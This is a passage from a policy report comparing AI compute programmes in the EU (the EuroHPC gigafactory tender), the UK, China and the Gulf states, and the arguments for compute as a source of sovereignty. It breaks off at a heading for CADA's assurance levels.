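- Layer 3 offers finished models and services such as translation or document analysis, along with guardrails and auditing tools. EuroHPC JU intends it mainly for public administrations and smaller firms.

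In the first contracts, public buyers would split their computing time at a medium site equally between Layer 2, which includes Layer 1, and Layer 3. At a large site, the split is 60 percent for Layer 2 and 40 percent for Layer 3. EuroHPC JU may shift the split by up to ten percent at first and can change it more freely in later contracts.

So much of the publicly bought compute would go to running existing models. For training a large model, EuroHPC JU could ask the consortium for a single block of chips, but the consortium would only have to provide it "on a best-efforts basis" because other customers would also be using the site.

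Since nobody knows what chips will cost in phase 2, EuroHPC JU has set a formula for adjusting the price per unit of performance:

New price = original price × (0.8 × inflation ratio × chip rental ratio + 0.2)

The inflation ratio follows European producer prices for electronics and energy. The chip rental ratio follows cloud companies' published hourly rates for three types of AI chip, so the price of "sovereign" compute depends partly on what Amazon, Microsoft and Google charge. If producer prices rose by 10% and rental rates halved, the new price would be 0.8 × 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.64 of the original. Public buyers would get most of the benefit of cheaper computing, and the specifications rule out an increase above the original price.

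### Who controls a gigafactory

EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty for this tender as the EU's ability to master key technologies and keep "autonomous control and oversight" over a gigafactory. The rules are stricter about location and ownership than about the supply of chips.

Every consortium needs a **coordinator** that leads the project rather than just acting as an administrative contact. It must be an EU company or public body under the effective control of EU entities or citizens. Even without majority ownership, a foreign investor could count as being in control if it has veto rights, a decisive role on the board or enough commercial leverage. If a company from an ineligible country later bought a consortium member, EuroHPC JU might have to end the contract.

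The rules are looser for consortium members other than the coordinator. The company that hosts the gigafactory needs only a legal seat in a member state. Other partners may come from eligible countries, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. An American company could therefore join a consortium, provided it didn't control the coordinator.

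The facilities must be in the EU and under the jurisdiction of a member state. Staff of the host or the coordinator must carry out critical tasks, such as system administration and disaster recovery, on EU territory. Operational data, including logs and metadata, must stay in the EU. EuroHPC JU also wants protection against foreign laws that apply across borders, such as those that let a non-EU court order the handover of data.

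The technology requirements are mostly plans. Consortia should have a European-controlled software stack in operation by the fourth year after opening. EuroHPC JU encourages them to add European chips in phase 2 if these are mature and competitive enough. Until then they will have to buy American chips, and letters of intent from major suppliers improve their scores. A gigafactory could therefore protect its data from foreign courts but still need a foreign government's permission to receive more processors.

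A gigafactory's operator must screen all requests for access. If an agreement with a customer from outside the EU might raise concerns about the Union's security, autonomy or strategic interests, the operator needs prior approval from a Public Governance Body. This body must also authorise substantial changes to the gigafactory's ownership, finances or legal structure, and major changes to its purpose. It would regularly monitor what types of users have access and how the operator screens them, and could suggest further measures.

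This screening provides more oversight of AI than anything in CADA's acceleration zones, because a public authority would at least learn who the customers are. But the specifications don't require a developer to tell the Public Governance Body what model it is training, or to let anyone test the model. The gigafactory must comply with the AI Act, and sensitive work such as defence-related research needs stronger security, including compliance with the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity rules.

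### The exemption for anchor customers

Large anchor customers can avoid most of the sovereignty conditions. EuroHPC JU lets these customers, which explicitly include hyperscalers, keep "operational autonomy" over the compute they rent and the services they sell from it. The sovereignty and data residency conditions don't apply to those services, and each anchor customer is responsible for governing the data in its own part of the site.

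If an American hyperscaler rented 60% of a gigafactory in Germany, an EU-controlled coordinator would still run the building and the core systems, and would have to prevent leaks there. But a German manufacturer that bought cloud services from the hyperscaler would be in much the same position as if it had used the hyperscaler's own data centre in Frankfurt, with its data in the EU but held by a company that answers to American courts.

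The passages that create the exemption don't limit what share of a site anchor customers may take. Bidders should present a "clear, proportionate and time-bound strategy" for widening their customer base, but EuroHPC JU lets them decide how quickly to do so.

The exemption exists for financial reasons. If public purchases cover only a small part of the cost, other customers have to cover the rest by renting capacity, and few can commit to tens of megawatts for years. Open Future points to the Commission's impact assessment for CADA, which found that data centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return. Without such customers, some gigafactories might never get a loan, and would then do nothing for European sovereignty.

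Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to make gigafactories viable are likely to be the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It also questions whether European developers and public institutions will need computing sites of this kind and size. The exemption probably makes sense as a way to open a site, but it works against the programme's purpose if the hyperscaler's share doesn't fall afterwards. A deadline for bringing that share below a set maximum would have dealt with this, but it would also have deterred some investors.

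EuroHPC JU still requires user screening in the anchor customer's part of the site and allows no exceptions, regardless of the commercial contract. This safeguard is significant on paper but may be difficult to apply, because a hyperscaler could have thousands of business customers on the same chips and would have to either screen them itself or give their details to the operator, who may also be a competitor. Bidders must propose a solution, which EuroHPC JU will score.

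### How EuroHPC JU will choose

Bids go through two rounds of scoring. Experts first assess technical quality, impact and financial feasibility, and reject any bid with fewer than 60 out of 100 points on one of these. The result counts for half of the final score. Scale and services count for a quarter, and price for another quarter. Multiplying the weights through gives each criterion's share of the final score:

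| Criterion | Share of final score |
|---|---|
| Price of computing time, adjusted for chip performance | 25% |
| Technical quality | 20% |
| Financial feasibility | 20% |
| Number of chips | 12.5% |
| Range and quality of services | 12.5% |
| EU added value, including technological sovereignty | 6% |
| Benefit to the European AI ecosystem | 4% |

Sovereignty carries little weight in the scoring, although the EU justifies the programme largely by sovereignty. Three of the technical criteria also consider EU jurisdiction or security, and together add 6.2%. A bid must score at least 35 out of 60 on EU added value to stay in the competition, so a perfect score there is only 25 points above the minimum, or 2.5 points in the final score. A bidder would lose the same 2.5 points by charging 11% more than the cheapest rival. A consortium that spent heavily on European software could easily lose more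 points on price than it gained on sovereignty.

These weights are defensible because EuroHPC JU only scores bids that have an EU-controlled coordinator and a site in the EU. The score therefore only has to distinguish between bids that are already sovereign enough. This defence is weaker for the exempt share of a site, where those conditions don't apply.

Proposals can earn more points for size than for sovereignty. A large site that planned 200,000 H100-equivalents for phase 2, instead of the minimum 100,000, would gain five points in the final score. The extra points stop at 200,000 for large sites and at 100,000 for medium sites. Consortia therefore have a reason to exceed the minimum but little reason to compete with the largest private clusters.

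Bids are not scored on trustworthy AI as a separate criterion. Security, trustworthiness and user support together form one criterion, worth 3% of the final score. Guardrails, safety compliance tools and auditing tools for the AI Act fall under Layer 3, where they are scored together with the models on offer for 6.25%. These tools are products for customers, and bidders get no points for helping public authorities test frontier models trained on the site.

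### Deadlines and bidders

EuroHPC JU originally set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for all bids. By early November it had moved the deadline for large sites to 3 December, and on 5 November it postponed the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. For technical reasons, companies that had already bid for either lot had to resubmit their bids.

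EuroHPC JU treats bids as confidential, so public information about them comes from companies and the press. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) described the most detailed plan, AI Gigafactory Northern, in mid-November. Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda want to run several sites as one gigafactory. They have named Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, and are still looking for a site in Sweden. Nokia would supply the network between the sites, and Nscale and Verda would provide platforms for training and running models. One of the sites would have to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents, so the others could be much smaller.

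Several consortia were forming in Germany, but their plans were less settled. In July, *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) named Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's parent group, as contenders. Polarise (2026), a Düsseldorf cloud company, announced in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium. By November, Deutsche Telekom had not decided whether to invest, though Höttges said he would prefer to build in Bavaria. On 4 December, the day after the deadline for large sites, *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026) cited a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had left a consortium led by the construction group Hochtief.

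EuroHPC JU originally planned to select the winners in early 2027 and have their gigafactories running within 18 months. It will now select the medium sites later, because their bids aren't due until February. If a consortium signed its contract in mid-2027 and used the full 18 months, its gigafactory would open at the end of 2028, with phase 2 still to come.

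## Targets and zones in the UK, China and the Gulf

The UK, China and the Gulf states also want more compute on their territory, but their methods differ from the EU's. The UK has a target for publicly funded compute and, separately, AI Growth Zones where private developers get help with power and planning. China's central government sets national totals and steers construction towards chosen regions. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia offer land, electricity and capital for campuses that mostly serve American companies, and they need American permission to import the chips.

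### The UK's target for public compute

In 2024 the British government asked the investor Matt Clifford to write an AI plan. Before the plan came out, the data centre trade publication DCD reported that he would recommend "computing zones" where building would be easier. The government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 and, according to Computer Weekly, committed to expanding the UK's sovereign compute at least 20-fold by 2030.

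The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025) set out plans to spend over £1 billion expanding the AI Research Resource, a pool of public machines, from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030, and up to £750 million more on a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027. Researchers, start-ups and public bodies can apply to use the pool, and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has a guaranteed share.

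Nearly all of the 21 exaFLOPS come from Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips. They reach that total only if one counts 8-bit operations with sparsity, which gives the highest figure (5,448 × 3.958 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 21.6 × 10¹⁸). On the same basis, 420 exaFLOPS is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the minimum size of one large EU gigafactory. That many chips would need about 90 to 130 MW of IT load.

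The budget looks tight even for that. Epoch AI estimates that the servers and network for a gigawatt of IT load cost $26 billion. At that price, and with chips as dense as those at Stargate Abilene, £1 billion would buy about 60,000 H100-equivalents. The government must be counting on cheaper chips, private partners or both. The roadmap does propose public-private partnerships, and it projects that annual investment will not pass £300 million until 2029.

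So far the total has barely moved. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an online map of public machines, showed 22 exaFLOPS in June 2026, with 21 from Isambard-AI and one from Dawn, a supercomputer in Cambridge. The government had promised to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold by spring 2026, according to a ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Even with that upgrade, the total would be around 27 exaFLOPS. To reach 420 by the end of 2030, public capacity would have to double roughly every year. Buying late is sensible when chips are improving quickly, but it leaves most of the spending to future budgets.

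### From a 6 GW forecast to a 6 GW target

In the roadmap, the government also forecast that the UK would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, three times the capacity of all its existing data centres. Private companies would build nearly all of it, and the public pool would account for about 2%.

The 6 GW target began as a forecast of demand. A UK government evidence annex cites a McKinsey projection that the IT load for AI in the UK would grow from 1.8 GW in 2024 to as much as 13.6 GW by 2035. But the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, published the same month as the roadmap, already called 6 GW a target and said the UK was unlikely to meet it at the current pace of construction. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* gave the figure a new justification, stating that the UK will require 6 GW by 2030 "to protect our national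 interest".

The change matters because the two justifications imply different responses to weak demand. If 6 GW is a forecast and customers don't appear, the country needs less capacity. If it is a security requirement, the government would have to find another way to pay for the missing capacity. The Treasury doesn't explain why national security needs 6 GW rather than 2 or 10.

Construction is well behind either version. Specification Online's *UK data centre take-up continues to concentrate on London* (2026), citing the property firm Savills, reports that the UK had 1,803 MW live in June 2026, 91% of it in London, and 242 MW under construction. Developers delivered a record 231 MW in 2025 but only 48 MW in the first quarter of 2026, with about 66 MW more due by the end of the year. Reaching 6 GW by the end of 2030 would take over 900 MW a year, four times the record. The real gap is wider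 because most existing British data centres aren't suitable for intensive AI work.

Other counts are higher. *Mapping the UK's data centres build out*, from the trade policy research centre CITP, found 2.0 GW live at the end of 2025, 0.87 GW under construction and another 10.88 GW announced or permitted. That pipeline would be more than enough if it were all built. But Science Works research published in late October, cited in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026), found that developers had started building only 13% of planned capacity and that more than two-fifths had no announced tenant. One contributor suggested that demand for compute in the UK might be low. If so, faster permits would help less than the government hopes.

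### How a site becomes an AI Growth Zone

In the EU's proposal, governments would choose the acceleration zones. In the UK, local authorities, data centre developers and energy companies apply. The UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025) lists what a site needs:

- at least 500 MW of power by 2030, with a letter from the grid operator or a credible plan to generate electricity on site
- enough water for 500 MW of AI infrastructure, confirmed by the local supplier
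- at least 100 acres of land available for construction by 2028
- planning permission, or a realistic plan to get it by 2028
- letters of support from local authorities

The government also favours larger sites, uncongested parts of the grid, nearby clean energy and links with universities. It doesn't ask applicants to name a customer, and its criteria don't cover who owns the data centre, whose chips it uses or what models its tenants may train.

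Developers want zone status largely because they can't get a grid connection, yet a site must show that it has power before it can become a zone. The guidance warns that the government's ability to speed up connections is "extremely limited" and that sites relying mainly on such help are unlikely to be viable. Five months later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) promised to cut the time to get power by up to five years.

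### What a zone receives

Under the department's plan for cutting that time, a zone gets priority for capacity freed when a project drops out of the queue for grid connections. Grid operators can also reserve capacity for a zone at a particular connection point. The government is exploring whether developers could build their own high-voltage lines and substations, and engineers from a new Connections Accelerator Service will help with individual cases.

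Some zones will get cheaper electricity from April 2027. Scotland's wind farms sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry south, which adds to the cost of running the system. Data centres near the wind farms can use that power, so the government will pass on the saving through discounts of up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. It estimates that a 500 MW data centre could save up to £80 million a year. At full load all year, a £24 discount would save £105 million, so the estimate seems to assume a Scottish site running at about three-quarters of capacity. At that load, a site of the same size in the North East would save about £47 million.

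The department proposed giving zones "significant weight" in national planning policy and protecting their land from other development. It is spending £4.5 million on a team of specialists to advise local planners. Ministers can take over an application from a local authority and decide it themselves, and the government is considering whether to cut the time for decisions on the largest projects from 18 months to 12. Local authorities in England will keep all the growth in business rates, a property tax on companies, from a zone for 25 years. This gives them an incentive to approve zones, as it could bring them £5–10 million per site each year.

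The planning and tax measures apply only to England, and the discount applies only where extra demand helps the grid. Of the five zones the government has designated, only the North East qualifies for both.

| Zone | Electricity discount | English planning and tax measures | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | none | yes | 1.4 MW public supercomputer, expected from October 2026 |
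| North East England (Blyth and Cobalt Park) | up to £14/MWh | yes | permissions rising, but Stargate UK paused |
| North Wales (Anglesey and Trawsfynydd) | none | no | designated |
| South Wales (Newport to Bridgend) | none | no | first commercial customer signed |
| Lanarkshire, Scotland | up to £24/MWh | no | £300 million of financing for two data centres |

The government has promised to work with the Scottish and Welsh authorities on planning, but can't simply apply its English reforms there.

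### What has been built, delayed or dropped

A minister told Parliament in May 2026 that companies had committed over £28 billion to the five zones, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* notes that such figures mostly describe promises and forecasts. The government's figure of 15,000 jobs is also a forecast. One proposed £10 billion campus in Northumberland would employ 400 people full-time on site, or one for every £25 million invested.

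Culham has been a zone the longest, since January 2025. Its first step is Sunrise, a £45 million supercomputer for fusion research. At 1.4 MW, it would use less than 0.3% of the power a zone is supposed to have. The UK government's *£45M for UK's first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* gave a target of June 2026 for switching it on, but Culham Campus' *60 years of fusion at Culham* now gives October.

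Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* draws on planning records obtained by the property data firm Search Acumen. South Oxfordshire, the district that contains Culham, granted one relevant permission in 2025, down from five in 2024 and eight in 2023. North Tyneside, part of the North East zone, granted ten, up from four, but many of those projects were already under way when the government designated the zone in September 2025. The numbers are small and large projects take time to reach a planning office, so these figures can't show that the zones have failed, but they give developers little reason to expect that zone status will speed up a decision.

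Progress is firmer in South Wales and Lanarkshire. The cloud company Nebius, the South Wales zone's first announced customer, has agreed to install AI equipment at Vantage's data centre campus in Newport. In Lanarkshire, investors are putting £300 million into expanding an existing data centre and building a second. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) says the zone will support more than 3,400 jobs.

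The best-known project has stalled. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* described a plan to rent up to 8,000 AI chips in early 2026, possibly rising to 31,000, at several sites including Cobalt Park. On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project and said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed. The government had already promised cheaper electricity in the North East, so either the discount was too small or energy costs weren't the only reason for the pause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) notes that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Guardian investigation which found that the company had apparently never visited one of the key sites before announcing the project.

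Projects outside the zones have had similar problems. Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 as the anchor customer for a £2 billion data centre that the British company Nscale planned in Loughton, Essex, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. The site won't get grid power until the 2030s. Nscale told Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, that it remained committed to the project.

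### The Data Centre Covenant

Nine days after that report, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced the Data Centre Covenant in the Budget. It extends the idea behind the zones to individual sites anywhere in the country. The government will help "strategic" data centres with planning and grid connections, and in exceptional cases let them generate their own electricity until they are connected. In return, they must pass tests on electricity costs, local investment, environmental standards, jobs and national security. The government encourages all other data centres to meet the tests but does not require them to.

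Some of the tests are specific. A new facility should draw no more than 1.3 times the power its computing equipment uses, and strategic sites must report their energy and water use every year. Others are open to negotiation, such as the "substantial investment" that a developer must agree with the local community. *Data Centre Covenant* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the government's description of the bargain as faster and more certain delivery in return for responsible development. But *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the Covenant doesn't define which sites are strategic, so developers can't yet tell whether they qualify.

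The Covenant and the zones come from different governments. Andy Burnham, who has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, wants to give regions more say over economic policy. Dods reported that the government hadn't yet confirmed which department would house the unit that manages the zones. The overall direction hasn't changed. In November the growth minister said that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure" projects (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

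### China: national totals and a move west

Most of China's computing users live near the east coast, where land and electricity are scarce. The west has plenty of both, including wind and solar power, so computing is cheaper to supply there. To address this mismatch, the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, and other ministries launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in February 2022 and named eight national hubs. The hubs in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou would take work that can tolerate delay, such as storage and training, and those around the large population centres would keep the rest.

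The Chinese state steers construction through approvals, network investment and cheap electricity, and provinces compete to host the sites. In October 2023, six government bodies set a national target of more than 300 exaFLOP/s of computing power by 2025, with 35% of it for AI computing, which Chinese officials call "intelligent computing". In December 2023, the central government added that the hubs should receive at least 60% of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025.

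China's intelligent computing alone had reached 2,185 exaFLOP/s by the end of June 2026, according to *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026), an article in Global Times from the state news agency Xinhua. That was 177% more than a year before, which puts the mid-2025 figure at about 790. Both figures are far above the 2025 target, but the comparison is probably misleading because earlier official totals generally used a more precise number format, which gives lower figures.

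Global Times doesn't give the number format for China's new total of 2,185 exaFLOP/s either. The total equals about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if the format is 8-bit, or 2.2 million if it is 16-bit, because an H100 runs half as fast at 16-bit. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so China's share would be between about 7% and 15%, or a little lower allowing for growth elsewhere since then. Even the low estimate is nearly twice the combined minimum size of all seven EU gigafactories.

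### Idle data centres in China

A province can meet a capacity target by building data centres even if nobody wants to use them. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were idle. Reuters reported in July 2025 that some data centres were running at only 20–30% of capacity, and that investors and local governments had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

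Local governments had supported AI data centres as a new source of growth, and many investors had little experience of running them. They often built for training, but demand then shifted towards inference, and some customers wanted machines close to their users. A remote site with poorly connected chips was useless for training a large model, and its distance from users made it little better for running a chatbot. The plan to move work west made the distance problem worse, but it didn't cause the poor connections between chips.

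In response, the central government's planning agency reviewed the sector and tightened the conditions for new projects, requiring developers to show demand. The industry ministry began working with the state telecoms companies on a national network to pool spare computing capacity and sell it to users elsewhere, with common standards due by 2028. Trading computing capacity is harder than trading electricity because Chinese data centres use chips from Nvidia, Huawei and several smaller firms, and software written for one company's chips often needs a lot of work before it runs well on another's.

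Utilisation has very likely risen since 2025, but the latest official figure doesn't show that the surplus has gone. The ministry told Xinhua that the nationwide utilisation rate of computing facilities was 71.4%. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports, even allowing for a surge in demand, and is about double the 30–40% that the think tank interface considers typical for clusters with many clients. The figure may be high because the ministry counts a chip as used when a customer has rented it, even if it is idle. A national average could also obscure the difference between empty sites in the west and busy ones in the east.

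### The Gulf: campuses for American compute

The Gulf states have cheap energy, large sovereign wealth funds and few domestic AI developers, so they offer to house other countries' compute. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 GW, about five times that of Amazon's New Carlisle site. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building it, and American companies are to operate most of the data centres. The first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will run. Its first 200 MW were due in 2026.

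These plans depend on US government approval. Since 2023 American exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, partly because Washington fears that China could get the chips or access to them. Exporters still needed licences after the campus was announced. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

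For G42 that would be roughly 88,000 H100-equivalents, enough for perhaps 75 MW of data-centre capacity. A full 5 GW campus would need dozens of approvals of that size, each giving the US government another chance to seek concessions. American companies also need licences to install chips in their own Gulf data centres, but have generally found them easier to get.

The terms of the UAE agreement went well beyond chip security. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. In return, it would get access to chips it couldn't otherwise buy. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal would allow imports of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Companies based elsewhere would therefore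 own or use most of the computing power in Abu Dhabi.

The UAE still gains from the other four-fifths. It earns rent and sells electricity, and its companies and ministries can use American AI services run on nearby machines. It also becomes more valuable to Washington, which may be worth as much to a small state as the computing. It is less certain how much of the profit and expertise stays in the country, as Shamir and Negele warned about earlier data centres there.

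Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, aims to have 1.9 GW of data centre capacity by 2030. Tanner's *AWS expands Humain AI Zone plans, Saudi Arabia cloud region on track* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has expanded its plans with Humain for an "AI Zone" that will open in 2028. Unlike a British zone, where any developer can seek help with permits, this is a commercial project between two companies.

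American cloud companies are also opening ordinary data centres for Saudi customers. AWS expected to launch its first Saudi cloud region in December 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026) reports that Microsoft's region would let government bodies and companies run AI applications inside the country. These regions may matter more than a giant campus to a Saudi hospital, which only needs to run AI models, not train them.

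### The programmes compared

The targets in the table are in units that don't convert neatly into one another, and several progress figures measure something slightly different from their targets.

| Programme | Target and unit | Deadline | Instrument | Stated purpose | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | 420 AI exaFLOPS | 2030 | public purchases and partnerships | research, innovation and sovereign capability | 22 exaFLOPS (June 2026) |
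| UK AI data centre capacity | 6 GW | 2030 | AI Growth Zones and the Data Centre Covenant | growth and, since 2026 more explicitly, national security | 1.8 GW of data centres of all kinds (June 2026) |
| UK AI Growth Zones | 500 MW per zone, over 1 GW in at least one | 2030 | grid priority, planning help, electricity discounts | investment and regional growth | five zones designated, over £28 billion promised |
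| China's national computing power | over 300 exaFLOP/s, 35% of it for AI | 2025 | central plans carried out by provinces and companies | growth of the digital economy | 2,185 exaFLOP/s for AI (June 2026), probably on a different measure |
| China's computing hubs | 60% of new computing power | 2025 | approvals, network links and cheap power | better use of western land and energy | 71.4% utilisation nationwide (June 2026), no regional split |
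| UAE–US AI campus | 5 GW | first 200 MW in 2026 | state-backed construction under US chip licences | a regional AI hub and closer ties with the US | licence for up to 35,000 chips for G42 (November 2025) |
| Saudi Arabia's Humain | 1.9 GW | 2030 | state-owned company with foreign partners | a domestic AI industry and less reliance on oil | AI Zone with AWS planned for 2028 |

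## The case for compute as a source of sovereignty

European governments rely on a few American companies for most of their cloud computing. The sovereignty case for compute programmes is based on the risk that these companies, or the US government, could stop cooperating. The European Commission, the Centre for Future Generations and RAND Europe's Shamir and Negele all want more compute on European soil, but they disagree about how important European ownership is.

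### Foreign providers and foreign laws

Three non-EU hyperscalers control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and hasn't recovered. The main dangers the Commission sees are that a foreign government could use a provider to get at Europeans' data or make the provider cut off service.

The first danger comes largely from the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. An American provider that receives a valid demand from US law enforcement has to hand over the data, even if the server is in Frankfurt. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) reports that the US and the EU have negotiated on and off since 2019 over a joint procedure, but that the talks have stalled. Propp, a former legal counsellor at the US mission to the EU, adds that the Dutch government cited the CLOUD Act when it recently blocked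 an American takeover of the company that operates the national ID system.

The second danger is the "kill switch". In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on senior officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The officials lost access to Visa, Mastercard, Amazon, Airbnb and Booking.com. Booking.com has its headquarters in Amsterdam but belongs to an American group, so its European address did not protect the officials. The case is evidence that the legal power to cut off services exists and that companies comply, but it is weaker evidence that Washington would use that power against a hospital or a ministry, since the sanctions targeted a few individuals.

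A foreign government might benefit from being able to cut off a country's computing services without ever doing it. A country that knows its tax office could go offline has a reason to give way in an unrelated trade dispute. In CADA's recitals, the Commission lists political and economic coercion among the risks, along with espionage, sabotage and monopoly pricing. The Commission also rejects the "sovereign" products that cloud companies have launched for European customers, because foreign law still applies to them. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* is less critical, finding that such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often just rearrange the dependencies.

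The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is more worried about capacity. Its *Special Compute Zones* puts the EU's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%, against nearly 75% for the United States, and warns that Europe could become a permanent consumer of AI that others develop. The figures are imprecise because they come from a sample of roughly a fifth of the world's AI supercomputers, but no plausible correction would close the gap. For sensitive uses such as healthcare and cybersecurity, the think tank wants EU-owned data centres in the EU, to shield the data from foreign legal access.

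It also calls for local machines for work that can't tolerate delay, such as inspecting goods on a fast production line, but a nearby data centre owned by an American company would meet that need equally well.

Shamir and Negele describe a problem that could arise even if no government is hostile. When demand for compute exceeds supply, European users compete for machines that their governments neither own nor control. Delays could then spread to power grids, hospitals and emergency services that have come to rely on AI.

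### Bargaining power without self-sufficiency

Shamir and Negele recommend that the EU pursue "strategic indispensability", which means hosting so much important AI infrastructure that it can negotiate for continued access to chips and the best models. They don't think the EU can free itself from foreign suppliers. Even a European-owned data centre would need American chips and imported networking equipment.

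The argument starts with AI companies' need for sites with a lot of electricity, which are scarce. Once a company has installed its chips in Europe, European law partly applies to them, whoever owns them, and both the company and its home government have something to lose in a dispute with the EU. Shamir and Negele expect this to matter more as AI becomes more capable, because whoever controls the strongest systems could demand political concessions in return for access. They would therefore count an American company's data centre in Europe as a gain for European autonomy.

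Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a country without the means to build everything itself should control a deliberately minimal amount of compute, pooled with other countries, so that it could reverse its dependence if it had to. Without this fallback, a government could not carry out a threat to ban a provider for breaking the rules without shutting down its own services.

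A country that wants bargaining power needs very large data centres, which mostly means foreign money, while a fallback can be small but has to be under the country's own control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI sovereignty as a series of such trade-offs, in which a state may want control over some parts of the technology and accept dependence in others. For countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty.

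### Where the chips are, who owns them and who supplies them

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) assess a country's compute sovereignty with three tests: the amount of AI compute on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. They applied the tests to nine cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the world market.

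Most countries fail the first test. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres). Only 132 of these, in 33 countries, had AI chips, and 24 of those countries had chips suited to training. The census covers public cloud services, so it leaves out machines such as JUPITER and private clusters such as Colossus. The researchers also found that European cloud companies matter within their region but not globally. The EU passes the first test. But three foreign companies hold most of its cloud market and Nvidia sells most of the chips, so it largely fails the second test and fails the third almost completely.

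To see what the tests mean in practice, suppose an American hyperscaler runs a data centre full of Nvidia chips in Sweden. A Swedish health authority uses it to run a model that reads X-rays.

The site passes the location test. Swedish inspectors can enter the building, Swedish courts can give the company orders, EU data protection law applies, and the US government cannot physically remove the chips.

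The site fails the ownership test. An American court could order the company to hand over the X-rays, and a sanctions order could oblige it to close the health authority's account. The company could do both from the United States. Sweden might seize the building in response, but Swedish engineers would then have to run the site without the company's passwords, software updates and support.

The site also fails the supply test. If the United States stopped chip exports, doctors might not notice until the site ran short of replacement chips, perhaps a year or two later.

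Changing the owner, and then the chips, shows what each test protects against.

| A foreign government... | US-owned site, Nvidia chips | EU-owned site, Nvidia chips | EU-owned site, European-designed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| demands data | the provider must normally comply | much safer, unless the owner also does business in that country | same as with Nvidia chips |
| orders the provider to drop a customer | service could end at once | much safer, with the same exception | same as with Nvidia chips |
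| stops chip exports | old chips run, no new ones arrive | old chips run, no new ones arrive | safer, but foreign factories and design software remain a weak point |

A European provider that does business abroad can still face demands from foreign authorities. Canadian prosecutors have ordered the French provider OVHcloud to supply data in a criminal case, and Propp notes that the company publicly acknowledges complying with the CLOUD Act. Still, European ownership removes most of the danger of a sudden cut-off. European chips would mainly help in a dispute that lasted for years.

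### CADA's four assurance levels

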